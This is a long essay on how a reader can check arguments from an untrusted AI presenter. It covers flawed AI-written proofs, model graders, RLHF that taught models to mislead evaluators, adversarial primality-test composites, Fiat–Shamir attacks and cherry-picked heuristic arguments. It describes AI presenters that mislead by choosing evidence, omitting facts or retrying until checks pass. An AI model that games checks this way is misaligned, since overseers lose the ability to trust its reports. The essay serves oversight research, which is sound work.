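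The referees often noticed that the AI solutions went through routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. A specialist who knows which steps are hardest will check those first. The engineer probably wouldn't know, and might assume that the hard steps were done carefully because the routine ones were.

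Specialists also disagreed with each other, though some of the disagreements may have been about how serious an error was. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used these solutions to test automatic graders. It dropped one error-prone system and then kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30, 13 of them flawed and three correct. With that mixture, if a reader accepted every correct proof and one flawed proof in ten, about 30 per cent of the proofs she accepted would be flawed.

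Newer systems did better on a third batch of ten problems in October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the referees' results for five systems. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. These counts include solutions with small, easily corrected errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling them with the earlier batch's results, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

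Under one of the scoring changes, an incorrect solution could score below zero while a blank one scored zero, which penalized systems for wasting a referee's time. Siege left five problems blank, yet it was right on only three of the five it attempted. A year earlier, *IMProofBench* (2025) had found that models almost never abstained and tended to offer convincing but incorrect proofs instead. Such penalties give a presenter a reason to make fewer attempts, but they work only if somebody eventually discovers the error.

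Expert time is expensive, so developers increasingly use models to grade proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that searched for proofs that a panel of model graders would pass. The system officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 30 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Its panel had passed proofs for all six problems, but the official human graders gave full marks to only four and one point out of seven to each of the other two. A separate jury of models that had not helped choose the proofs also credited the two bad ones. Two proofs are a small sample, but shared blind spots would produce this result, and it suggests that a second model may add much less protection than the calculation for independent readers implies.

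Models are useful but imperfect graders of proofs that nobody has selected to fool them. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 17 proofs in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. The model gave the flawed proof the worse score in 81 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a panel of models to accept a proof unanimously let fewer bad proofs through than a majority vote did, but rejected more good ones. A checker who distrusts the source would normally want unanimity.

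Models are more helpful when they point to a specific mistake. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined 29 errors that a model had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez had AI check a few dozen published papers. It flagged five, and he confirmed all five mistakes. He says he can verify a claim such as "Lemma 3.2 fails for n = 2" in a few minutes, while certifying a whole paper could take weeks.

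A reported mistake is itself a short argument that the reader can check, so it doesn't matter who found it or why. Debate between two AIs builds on the same idea. The engineer could safely ask several AIs she doesn't trust to look for mistakes in the memo. But if they report none, she has only their word that the memo has none.

Selection can make a check that finds no errors even less informative. Proofs and Prompts describes a study in which the rate of major errors fell from about 6 per cent to 1.5 per cent in 137 papers from August and September 2026. Tim Gehrunger, one of its authors, thinks that many mathematicians had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that models may find it harder to spot errors in AI-written arguments. Papers have probably improved, but when authors revise until a model finds no more errors, any that remain are ones that the model can't detect.

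### Training models to convince or to be checkable

A presenter doesn't need to make 300 attempts to persuade each reader if it has already made them during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model towards answers that people rate highly. Participants had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. This training raised the rate at which they approved wrong answers by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks. The models had not become better at the tasks, and nobody had told them to mislead anyone.

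The models were small, the evaluators were short of time, and the tasks were not proofs. Still, the training rewarded answers for persuading the evaluators, so wrong answers that looked right received the same reward as right ones. If a model learned to write prose proofs this way, even the first proof an engineer saw would be the result of many earlier attempts, selected for how well they persuaded evaluators.

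Developers can also train for the opposite result. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model to solve school arithmetic problems and a small one to check the solutions. In some rounds the large model had to write correct solutions that the checker would accept, and in others wrong ones that would fool it. Over training, the small model became harder to fool. People with little time also judged the honest solutions more accurately, but they got worse at judging the deceptive ones.

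The honest version was easier to check but solved fewer problems than a model that OpenAI trained for correctness alone. A hospital might gladly accept that tradeoff. However, the engineer can't tell from the memo which kind of training produced it, and the same method produces both an unusually clear presenter and one unusually good at deceiving her.

### Declining to be moved

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric reconstruction of ancient history and finding it convincing. He then found a rebuttal convincing, and then a reply to the rebuttal. He concluded that a skilled arguer could persuade him of almost anything in a field he didn't know. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence, and he should keep his original belief or defer to the recognised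 experts.

The odds calculation supports Alexander's policy only in some situations. If there were 300 attempts, the engineer loses almost nothing by ignoring the memo, since a proof that convinces her barely changes the odds. If there was only one, she ignores evidence that favors the claim 50 to 1, and the hospital may keep using worse pumps because she rejected a sound argument. If everyone followed the policy, no outsider could correct an expert consensus. Alexander acknowledges this and is glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because they are the ones who notice when something everybody believes is wrong.

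The right policy therefore depends on q and n, and the engineer knows neither. She could try to measure q by asking a colleague to mix flawed proofs with sound ones and seeing how many flawed ones she catches. But to be 95 per cent confident that q is below 1 per cent, she would have to catch about 300 flawed proofs in a row, and the test would cover only the kinds of flaw her colleague thought of. An AI can write and discard drafts so easily that she should assume n is large unless she has evidence otherwise.

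A reader can also act on an argument without changing her belief. A memo that seems convincing is a good reason to ask for a version that a machine can check. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that mathematicians who report AI-generated proofs have a duty to supply such a version, because these proofs are often wrong in subtle ways. AI can now write formal proofs quickly, so a presenter with a sound argument about software loses little if the reader won't accept it in prose.

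The policy does the most harm when an argument can't be formalized. Suppose the AI argued in its memo that the hospital's own safety rules, read together, require it to withdraw its old pumps. The argument could be valid, but it would depend on what words like "foreseeable" and "adequate" mean in those rules, which a kernel can't determine. If the engineer can't follow the argument and doesn't let it persuade her, the old pumps stay on the wards until she finds someone who can follow it.

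## Randomised tests: make sure the checker chooses the cases

A checker can test some claims at random points instead of following a proof. Such a test never proves the claim, but its chance of error can be far smaller than the chance of missing a mistake in a long prose argument. This holds only if the checker chooses the points, because the same results can be worthless if the presenter chose them.

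### How the Miller–Rabin test works

Encryption software often has to check whether a number hundreds of digits long is prime. Trying every possible divisor would take far too long, so most software uses the Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller devised in 1976 and Michael Rabin later turned into a randomised test.

To test an odd number n, write n − 1 as 2ᵉ × d, where d is odd, and pick a smaller number a, called the base. Find the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n, then keep squaring, taking the remainder each time, until the power reaches n − 1. If n is prime, the last remainder is always 1, and a square leaves remainder 1 only if the number being squared leaves 1 or −1 (where −1 means n − 1). So for a prime, the sequence of remainders either starts at 1 or reaches −1 along the way. If either happens, n passes for base a. Otherwise n is certainly composite, meaning it has factors other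 than 1 and itself, and a is called a witness. For example, to test 15 with base 2, write 14 as 2 × 7. Dividing 2⁷ by 15 leaves 8, and dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is composite.

Composites can also pass, but according to MathWorld, an odd composite does so for at most a quarter of the bases. The probability that a given odd composite passes for k independent random bases is therefore at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a trillion for twenty bases. Someone who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that a number is composite, and then sees it pass for twenty random bases she picked herself, should end with odds of more than a billion to 1 that it is prime.

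The number 3,215,031,751 shows why it matters that the checker draws the bases. It equals 151 × 751 × 28,351, yet it passes the test for bases 2, 3, 5 and 7. According to PrimePages' *3215031751* (2004), it is the only composite below 25 billion that passes for all four.

Here n − 1 is 2 × 1,607,515,875, so n passes if a to the power 1,607,515,875 leaves 1 or −1 on division by n. Dividing the same power by any of n's three prime factors always leaves 1 or −1, unless a is a multiple of that factor, and n passes only if all three remainders are the same. For bases 2 and 5 all three are 1, and for bases 3 and 7 all three are −1. For base 11 they are 1, −1 and −1, which shows that n is composite. The three remainders are the same in two of the eight possible combinations, so about a quarter of all bases pass.

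A presenter's list of bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, even with correct calculations, is no evidence that the number is prime, because anyone free to pick the bases can produce such a list for this composite as easily as for a prime. A longer list wouldn't help, because the presenter has 797,343,750 passing bases to choose from. If the checker had drawn four bases at random, the number would have passed all four only about once in 260 tries.

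The presenter's choice no longer matters if the bases are known to catch every composite. Only one composite below 25 billion, 3,215,031,751, passes for those four bases, so passing proves that any other number in that range is prime. For larger numbers, Miller showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite n has a witness below 70(ln n)². His result needs the hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions, which Alpöge's Lean proof covers, so checking every base up to that bound is now a deductive proof. For a 1,024-bit number, that means checking roughly 35 million bases, which takes much longer than checking twenty random ones.

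### Whether a random test can replace a proof

In practice, mathematicians use numbers that have passed the Miller–Rabin test, but they don't accept a pass as proof that a number is prime. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, quotes the computer scientist David Harel, who thought such methods good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival" but not for mathematical truth.

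Fallis looked for a goal connected with knowledge that would justify mathematicians' preference for proofs, and found none that satisfied him. The goal of avoiding error doesn't justify it. Trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to the square root of n, counts as a proof, but it takes so many steps that someone is more likely to slip up in it than in a short random test. The probability that chance makes the random test give a wrong answer can be made as small as anyone likes. Mistakes in proofs aren't always easier to find later, either. Fallis cites two groups of topologists who proved contradictory results and could not find the error in either proof, whereas someone who doubts a random test can draw more bases. The goal of understanding why a result is true doesn't justify the preference either, because many accepted proofs, including trial division, give little such understanding.

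Easwaran replied that such a test is not transferable. An author who drew the bases at random knows they were random, but a reader sees only a list of bases for which the number passed. The author may have picked those bases to make the number pass.

Making everyone use the same public list, such as successive digits of π, would stop an author from choosing the test cases, but Easwaran points out that the author could still choose the number to suit the list. The author couldn't do this if the argument needed one particular number to be prime. But if it needed only some member of a large set to be prime, the author could search the set for a composite that passed.

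Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, answers that readers can ignore the author's bases and draw their own. Jackson treats the author's list as only a record of what the author did, and says the argument readers need is "this number is prime, as you can confirm with Miller–Rabin". Jackson adds that readers of an ordinary proof also have to fill in steps the published version leaves out, and that they do so differently. Easwaran had already considered this reply and thought that rerunning the test with new bases passes on evidence, as repeating an experiment does, rather than the same proof.

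The two largely agree on what matters to a checker. Test results are strong evidence if the checker chose the bases, but if the author chose them, the results are no evidence unless the checker trusts the author. Whether to call the result a transferable proof matters less to a checker, who only has to decide what to believe.

Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, defends the mathematicians differently. In his example, either every ball in an urn is white or more than three-quarters are black. After many random draws, all white, every ball is almost certainly white. Hamami thinks most people would still deny *knowing* that the next ball won't be black, just as people deny knowing that a lottery ticket will lose. If so, they shouldn't claim to know that a number is prime because it passed a random test. Hamami may be right about the word "know",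 but this argument gives the checker no reason to change her odds.

### Composites built to fool real software

Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, showed that Easwaran's worry applies to software that people use. Two devices can agree on a secret key over a public channel by doing arithmetic with a large prime, which one of them may have received from a server. A dishonest server could send a specially constructed composite instead and later work out the secret. The receiving device is then the checker, and it relies on its primality test for protection.

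The researchers examined the tests in widely used cryptographic libraries and built composites to pass them. These are some of the results, where t is the number of rounds, with one base per round:

| Library | How it chose the bases | Documented chance of accepting a composite | Chance the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibTomMath | the first t primes on a fixed list of 256 | 4⁻ᵗ | 100% |
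| JSBN | at random from the primes below 1,000 | below 2⁻ᵗ | 100% |
| GNU GMP | from a generator that always started in the same state | 4⁻ᵗ | 100% for up to 15 rounds |
| OpenSSL | at random from all smaller numbers | below 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1 in 16 |

LibTomMath used a fixed public list, and the researchers constructed a composite number that passes with it, as Easwaran had predicted. JSBN drew primes at random, but only from those below 1,000. The researchers built a composite that passes for all of them, so it passes however many rounds the user asks for.

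GMP's generator started in the same state each time, so anyone who knew n could calculate its bases in advance, even though they looked random and differed from one number to the next. A well-chosen composite has about a one-in-a-billion chance of passing 15 rounds, the minimum that GMP's documentation suggested. The researchers searched among numbers of a favourable form until one passed, using about 34,000 hours of processor time. That number will pass those 15 rounds every time anyone runs them.

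OpenSSL failed for a different reason. It chose its bases unpredictably but ran only two rounds on a 2,048-bit number, a count calculated for numbers that are themselves random. Two rounds are plenty for a number the software has just generated itself, because most large composites pass for very few bases. But a hostile presenter can send a composite that passes for almost a quarter of all bases, and two rounds accept such a number about one time in sixteen. To get the error down to 2⁻⁸⁰ for every composite, the software needs 40 rounds.

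A one in sixteen chance of passing a composite number may be enough for a sender who can keep trying. If the program quietly rejects each composite and asks for another number, eleven attempts give a better than even chance that one gets through. A failed round proves that the number is composite, so it makes more sense to treat the first failure as evidence about the sender than to ask for another number.

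Albrecht and colleagues recommended the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round with a different kind of test. Nobody has found a composite that passes it, and several libraries adopted it or planned to. But nobody has proved that no such composite exists, and there is an informal argument that infinitely many do. The recommendation is therefore defeasible, unlike the bound for random bases, which is a theorem. Massimo and Paterson later designed a test whose guarantee covers all inputs, so that developers don't have to work out whether a number might come from an adversary (*A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*).

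### Committing before the questions arrive

Computer scientists have developed a general method, the interactive proof, in which the checker chooses what to test. A prover, who may be dishonest, tries to convince a verifier by answering the verifier's random questions, called challenges.

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains the idea with the example of a student who has answered 100 homework problems. The student locks each answer in its own box. The professor then draws ten numbers out of a hat, the student opens those boxes, and she grades those ten answers. Because he locks up all his answers before she draws the numbers, he can't put his effort into only the ten she will grade.

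Locking the boxes is the student's commitment, which can also be made digitally. A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash, so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. If the student publishes the hash of each answer, he can't change an answer later without being detected.

Checking ten problems out of 100 is a fairly weak test. If twenty answers are wrong, the professor has about a 10 per cent chance of drawing only correct ones. If only one is wrong, she has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Interactive proofs avoid this weakness by rewriting the claim so that even a single error shows up almost anywhere the checker looks.

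Randomised tests usually use polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most 100 can have the same value at no more than 100 points. Suppose a prover commits to such a polynomial and claims that it equals another one, which the verifier can evaluate but which would take too long to write out. The verifier picks one of a trillion points at random and compares the two values there. A false claim passes this test with a probability of at most 100 in a trillion, or one in ten billion. The prover has to commit before the verifier picks the point, because a prover who already knew the point could easily choose a wrong polynomial with the right value there.

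### When a hash function replaces the verifier

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who asked the questions, because anyone else might suspect that she and the prover had arranged them beforehand. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed calculating the questions from a hash of the prover's commitment. The output looks random, and the prover can't know it before settling on a commitment, so he can generate the questions and answer them alone. Anyone can check the record later. Cryptocurrencies and many other systems use this method to confirm calculations by untrusted computers.

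The prover can, however, try again in private. If the student with twenty wrong answers changes the spacing in one of them, the hash changes and picks ten new problems. After thirty versions, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one picks only correct answers, and he publishes that one. GMP had a similar weakness because its bases depended only on the number under test. Real systems therefore make each attempt far less likely to succeed. *VRMaaS* (2026), which describes a way to verify AI models that score other models' answers, bounds one part of this risk at Q / 2ᵏ for a prover who makes Q attempts with k-bit hashes. With 128-bit hashes, this bound is negligible even for a billion billion attempts.

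The hash also has to cover everything the prover could still change. In a weak Fiat–Shamir attack, the prover leaves part of the claim out of the hash, sees the challenge, and then chooses that part to fit the challenge. *VRMaaS* therefore feeds the full public statement and all the prover's earlier messages into the hash before it draws each challenge.

Both precautions assume that the hash function behaves like a source of pure chance, an idealisation called the random oracle model. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that Fiat–Shamir is secure under this assumption. But a real hash function is a fixed program that the prover can also run. In the early 2000s, researchers built protocols that failed for this reason, but only by designing them to fail.

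In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a version of a standard proof system called GKR. GKR lets a prover show that a particular program produces a particular output, given some secret input. They built a program that can take its own hash as input and work out which challenges the hash will generate. The program then arranges its internal steps so that the ones being checked look right. The proof passes even though the program never produced the claimed output, and the attack works with any hash function.

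They could also hide this program inside a useful one. Quanta Magazine gives the example of an altered homework grader. It gives every assignment the same grade as the original would, so testing it on sample homework would not reveal the change. But a student could use it to "prove" that it had marked his wrong answers correct.

Here again, the presenter fits the claim to the test, as the researchers did with GMP. A live verifier defeats the attack, because no program can calculate the result of dice she hasn't rolled yet. The attack also needs a program that the prover designed, so it is much harder when the checker writes the program herself.

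Experts disagree about the practical danger. The security writer Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but calls the situations where it applies "highly contrived" and doesn't expect it to break real systems. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University worries more about ordinary bugs. Ran Canetti of Boston University thinks the attack is probably serious, since programmers often modify complex code and an attacker could slip something in. Schneier's point is reassuring about programs people wrote for ordinary purposes, but less so when the presenter writes the program and wants a particular answer, because the presenter then has a reason to contrive the program.

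Polyhedra, a company whose system was vulnerable, quickly released a patch. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) proposed another defence. Both keep the program under test simpler than the hash function, so that it can't contain the hash function and use it to predict the challenges. Rothblum warned that other attacks might still exist.

The underlying assumption is still unproved. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a partly computer-checked proof that one use of GKR is sound when the challenges are random, but it explicitly leaves out the step that replaces them with a hash. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) notes that cryptographers generally treat proofs in the random oracle model as strong evidence of security, and that such proofs suffice for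 many applications. This evidence is defeasible, as the 2025 attack showed.

### Sampling an AI's work

The checker should therefore settle what the claim is, make the presenter commit to all of the work, and only then draw the cases to inspect, using randomness that the presenter could neither predict nor influence. She should choose how many cases to draw by assuming that the claim is false in the way that sampling is least likely to reveal, since an interested presenter may have produced exactly that kind of work.

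Suppose the hospital's pumps have recorded 20,000 alarms, and the AI labels each one harmless or dangerous. The engineer saves a copy of every label, then rolls dice to select 300 alarms and investigates those herself. If at least 1 per cent of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the 300 would be less than 5 per cent. The AI's motives don't affect this figure, because the AI finished labelling before anyone knew which alarms she would pick.

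The figure depends on the 20,000 alarms being the complete set. They came from the pumps' memory, so the engineer knows that none are missing. If the AI had collected them, a random sample would show only how well it had labelled the alarms it collected. Selective reporting of finished trials causes the same problem.

She also has to count any error she finds against the whole batch. If the AI could correct each error and ask for a fresh sample, it could repeat this until a sample happened to contain no errors. If the AI submits a revised batch, she should check a larger sample of it.

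A clean sample would still be weak evidence against rare mistakes. If the AI had mislabelled only one of the 20,000 alarms, the one from an overdose, 300 random draws would have a 1.5 per cent chance of finding it. Miller–Rabin does much better because a composite number fails for at least three-quarters of the bases, so a few random bases are very likely to expose it. The engineer can accept at face value that the AI's labels are mostly right, but to rule out a single missed overdose she would have to check every alarm, or find a test that such a mistake would fail for almost every random choice.

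## Heuristic arguments: when every step is proved and the estimate still misleads

When mathematicians can't find a proof and a random sample won't settle the question, they often use a heuristic argument, which estimates the answer by assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Even if every other step is proved, a presenter who chooses which steps to show can push the estimate far from the truth.

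### The presumption of independence

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use twin primes to explain this kind of reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A random whole number between 1 and N has a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so does the number two above it. Calculating how often both are prime is extremely hard, so the estimate treats the two events as independent and multiplies their probabilities. This gives a probability of about 1/ln²N, or about N/ln²N pairs up to N. That total grows without limit as N increases, so the estimate predicts infinitely many pairs.

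The multiplication relies on the presumption of independence. Someone who knows how likely two events are, but not how they are related, assumes they are independent and drops the assumption on finding a connection.

The same steps also predict about N/ln²N pairs of primes x and x + 1 up to N, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The calculation accounted for randomness in which numbers are prime, but not for the chance that someone had overlooked a connection between x being prime and x + 1 being prime.

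With twin primes, whether x is prime also affects the chance that x + 2 is prime, though more mildly. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on partly offsets this, so the estimate rises by about 30 per cent overall. For N = 1 billion, the simple formula gives 2.3 million pairs and the corrected one gives 3.1 million. The true number is about 3.4 million. It is higher than the corrected estimate mostly because primes are more common among smaller numbers than near a billion.

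Such estimates have a good record in number theory. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of whether a number has an even or an odd number of prime factors. If this behaved like coin flips, the counts of the two kinds among the first N numbers would differ by roughly √N. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026, implies that the difference grows hardly any faster than that, so the estimate was right. Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled problems from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than 75 per cent of the sample. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they could not measure how often they could have argued as convincingly for something false.

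The presumption is riskier when an interested party applies it. Suppose the pump has two flow sensors, each of which fails on one day in a thousand. The AI multiplies the two probabilities and estimates that both will fail on one day in a million. If the sensors share a battery that causes half of each one's failures, both will fail on at least one day in 2,000, which is 500 times the estimate. An AI that knows about the battery can mislead the engineer just by not mentioning it. It couldn't have misled her this way about the upper limit of one day in a thousand, because the sensors can't both fail more often than either one fails, whether or not they share a battery.

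### Heuristic estimators

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted to make this reasoning precise enough for a computer to apply, as proof assistants have done for proofs. They call the program they have in mind a heuristic estimator. It turns whatever arguments someone supplies into a number, but doesn't look for arguments itself.

| | Proof verifier | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a statement and a purported proof | a quantity and any number of arguments |
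| Output before any good argument | undecided | a default guess |
| Output after a good argument | proved or disproved | a revised guess |
| Effect of further arguments | none | may change the guess again |

They would like an estimator to have six properties:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- Given a proof that X is at least zero, it never gives X a negative estimate.
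- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

The 2022 paper "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" identifies no program with all six of the properties it lists. Its best attempt tracks the correlations that an argument points out and treats the rest as zero, which can make its estimates badly wrong. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An argument points out that X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but omits the correlation between X and Z. The program then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2. A square can't be negative, so the mistake is obvious here, but a wrong positive estimate could have gone unnoticed.

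The list doesn't require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Christiano and colleagues leave this out because they think even an ideal estimator would fail to meet it. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to expect one over the other, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

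Nobody picked that proof in order to mislead. If someone decides to reveal A before knowing its value, the estimate improves on average, since the expected squared error falls from 3 to 2. A presenter who knows all three values can instead reveal the one that makes the estimate worst. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with proofs, which in their view always bring people closer to the truth, whatever their source. They are right about the statement a proof establishes, but a proof can still mislead someone who uses it to estimate something else, as the proof that A = 1 misleads someone who uses it to guess the sum.

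### Forty true proofs and a wrong guess

An appendix to the same paper describes what a hostile presenter can do with long sums. For example, suppose a sum has 100 terms, of which 60 are +1 and 40 are −1, so the total is 20. Someone who knows only that each term is +1 or −1 can be sure that the sum lies between −100 and 100, and their best guess is 0.

A presenter now proves the values of the 40 negative terms and shows nothing else. An estimator that leaves the other 60 at their default of 0 moves its guess from 0 to −40, which increases its error from 20 to 60. The proofs also narrow the range of possible sums. The other 60 terms must add up to something between −60 and 60, so the full sum must lie between −100 and 20. The true sum, 20, is within that range. The presenter's choice of terms determined which end of the range moved, but it couldn't exclude the true value.

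The estimate depends heavily on whether the checker extrapolates from the terms she has seen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group behind most of this work, wants estimators that never assume unseen cases resemble seen ones. The table compares estimates with and without extrapolation, using a typical result for the random draw.

| Who chose the 40 terms | Guess without extrapolating | Guess with extrapolating | Proved range |
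|---|---|---|---|
| a presenter who wants a low answer | −40 | −100 | −100 to 20 |
| the checker, at random | 8 | 20 | −52 to 68 |
| a presenter who wants a high answer | 40 | 100 | −20 to 100 |

Refusing to extrapolate limits the damage from a hostile presenter, but it wastes most of the information in a fair sample. Even then, although each proved term moves the estimate by the right amount, the estimate can still mislead because the presenter chooses which terms to prove.

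A checker who knows the presenter's reporting rule can make a much better estimate. If the presenter chose those 40 positions before looking, the right guess is −40. If it always proves 40 negative terms, picked at random from all the negative ones, the right guess is about −0.4, because almost any set of 100 terms would have contained at least 40 negative ones. If it proves every negative term, the other 60 must be positive and the sum is exactly 20. The 40 proofs are the same in each case, so no program given only the proofs can determine which guess is right. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a heuristic estimator does not reason about how someone selected the arguments.

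The danger grows with the number of terms. A sum of a million random terms, each +1 or −1, is typically about 1,000 away from zero. About half a million of the terms are negative, so if a presenter proves the values of only the negative terms, the estimate falls to around −500,000.

Christiano and colleagues think the problem may be confined to badly behaved quantities. In these examples, large positive and negative parts nearly cancel, and a presenter can show one part without the other. If a sum had 100 terms, each between 0.9 and 1.1, proving the values of only the 50 largest could move the estimate by at most 5 from its default of 100. For twin primes, any argument that greatly changed the estimate would be a major discovery in number theory. But Christiano and colleagues could not say precisely which quantities are well behaved, and a checker who knows less than the presenter may not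 be able to tell.

### Combining arguments

An estimator accepts arguments from anyone, so hearing from both sides can correct the guess. If an opponent proves the 60 positive terms, the guess becomes exactly 20. But by then every term has been proved, and an exchange that stops earlier can still mislead.

Suppose that a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 equal 2 and 200 equal −1, so the total is 0. Two presenters take turns, each proving one term that helps its own side, and the guess is the sum of the terms proved so far. After 50 turns each, the guess is 100 − 50 = 50, and after 100 turns each it is 100, because the first presenter's terms are larger. It returns to 0 only after the second presenter proves the remaining 100 terms alone. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar infinite sum whose true total is finite but for which the guess grows without limit as the debate continues.

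The estimate may never settle, even when the answer has proved bounds. The same appendix gives an example of a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1. However many terms the estimator has been shown, a presenter can find more that move the estimate from nearly −1 to nearly 1, and then others that move it back.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for a rule about how an estimator should combine arguments. Their principle is that it should not be able to predict its own errors. As an example, they add up the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Each digit is 4.5 on average, so the default estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty bring it to the true total, 78. Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its next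 estimate to be 90, because if it expected anything else it should already have changed its guess. In symbols,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set taken from Π.

The rule is sensible if nobody chose the arguments for what they prove. But suppose the engineer knows that a presenter will prove only the digits that are 4 or lower. About ten of the twenty will qualify, with an average of 2 instead of 4.5, so she can predict that the estimate will fall from 90 to about 65. An estimator could satisfy the equation for every fixed set of arguments and still be predictably wrong when given the set this presenter selects.

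Christiano and colleagues found problems even without a hostile presenter. An estimator might satisfy the equation by recognising questions about its own output and treating them as a special case, so they tried requiring errors to average out over many similar problems instead. In one fairly simple setting, finding the best weighted combination of two estimates was as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

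In another setting, they combined three estimates of a matrix's permanent, which is a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and column. The combination that was best on average gave slightly negative answers for some matrices with no negative entries, such as a three-by-three matrix of eight 0s and one 1. They abandoned this approach, partly because the choice of which problems to average over seemed arbitrary. That choice matters even more to a checker, because a presenter may pick a problem on which a method that is good on average does badly.

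### Surprise accounting

Another idea is to score the arguments themselves. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes adding the surprise that remains in a fact after it has been explained to the surprise in the explanation itself. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip.

The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as correctly predicting 256 coin flips, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit to state. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is about 106 bits, and the total with the explanation is 107.

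A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half. For any input, one half outputs TRUE, so the final OR gate does too. This explanation takes 23 bits: 1 for the last gate, 15 for the matching pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the matching pattern of AND and OR gates. It leaves no surprise, and it is also a proof.

A list of 40 proved terms scores badly by this measure, because it needs 40 separate calculations to account for 40 coin flips. But suppose the negative terms are exactly those whose position ends in 0, 3, 5 or 7. There are 210 ways to choose four final digits out of ten, so this rule takes only about 8 bits to state. A presenter who proves that the terms in those positions are negative, without mentioning the other 60, has a short argument with an excellent score, and it still moves the guess to −40.

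Christiano and colleagues conceded in 2024 that surprise accounting would not stop cherry-picked arguments from misleading an estimator, though they thought it would help people search for good arguments. The score also depends on which alternatives the scorer considers possible. An OR gate counts as 1 bit if it is one of two possible gates, but 4 bits if it is one of the sixteen possible gates with two inputs. A checker should therefore not let the presenter choose the set of alternatives.

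### Estimating what a neural network will do

ARC wants heuristic arguments mainly for neural networks, where it expects full proofs to be infeasible. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, even interactions that hardly affect the result. Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small network trained on a simple task. The longest proof, which checked every input, gave the tightest bound, and shorter proofs gave looser ones. ARC's heuristic estimates for the same network came much closer to its true accuracy, but without a guarantee.

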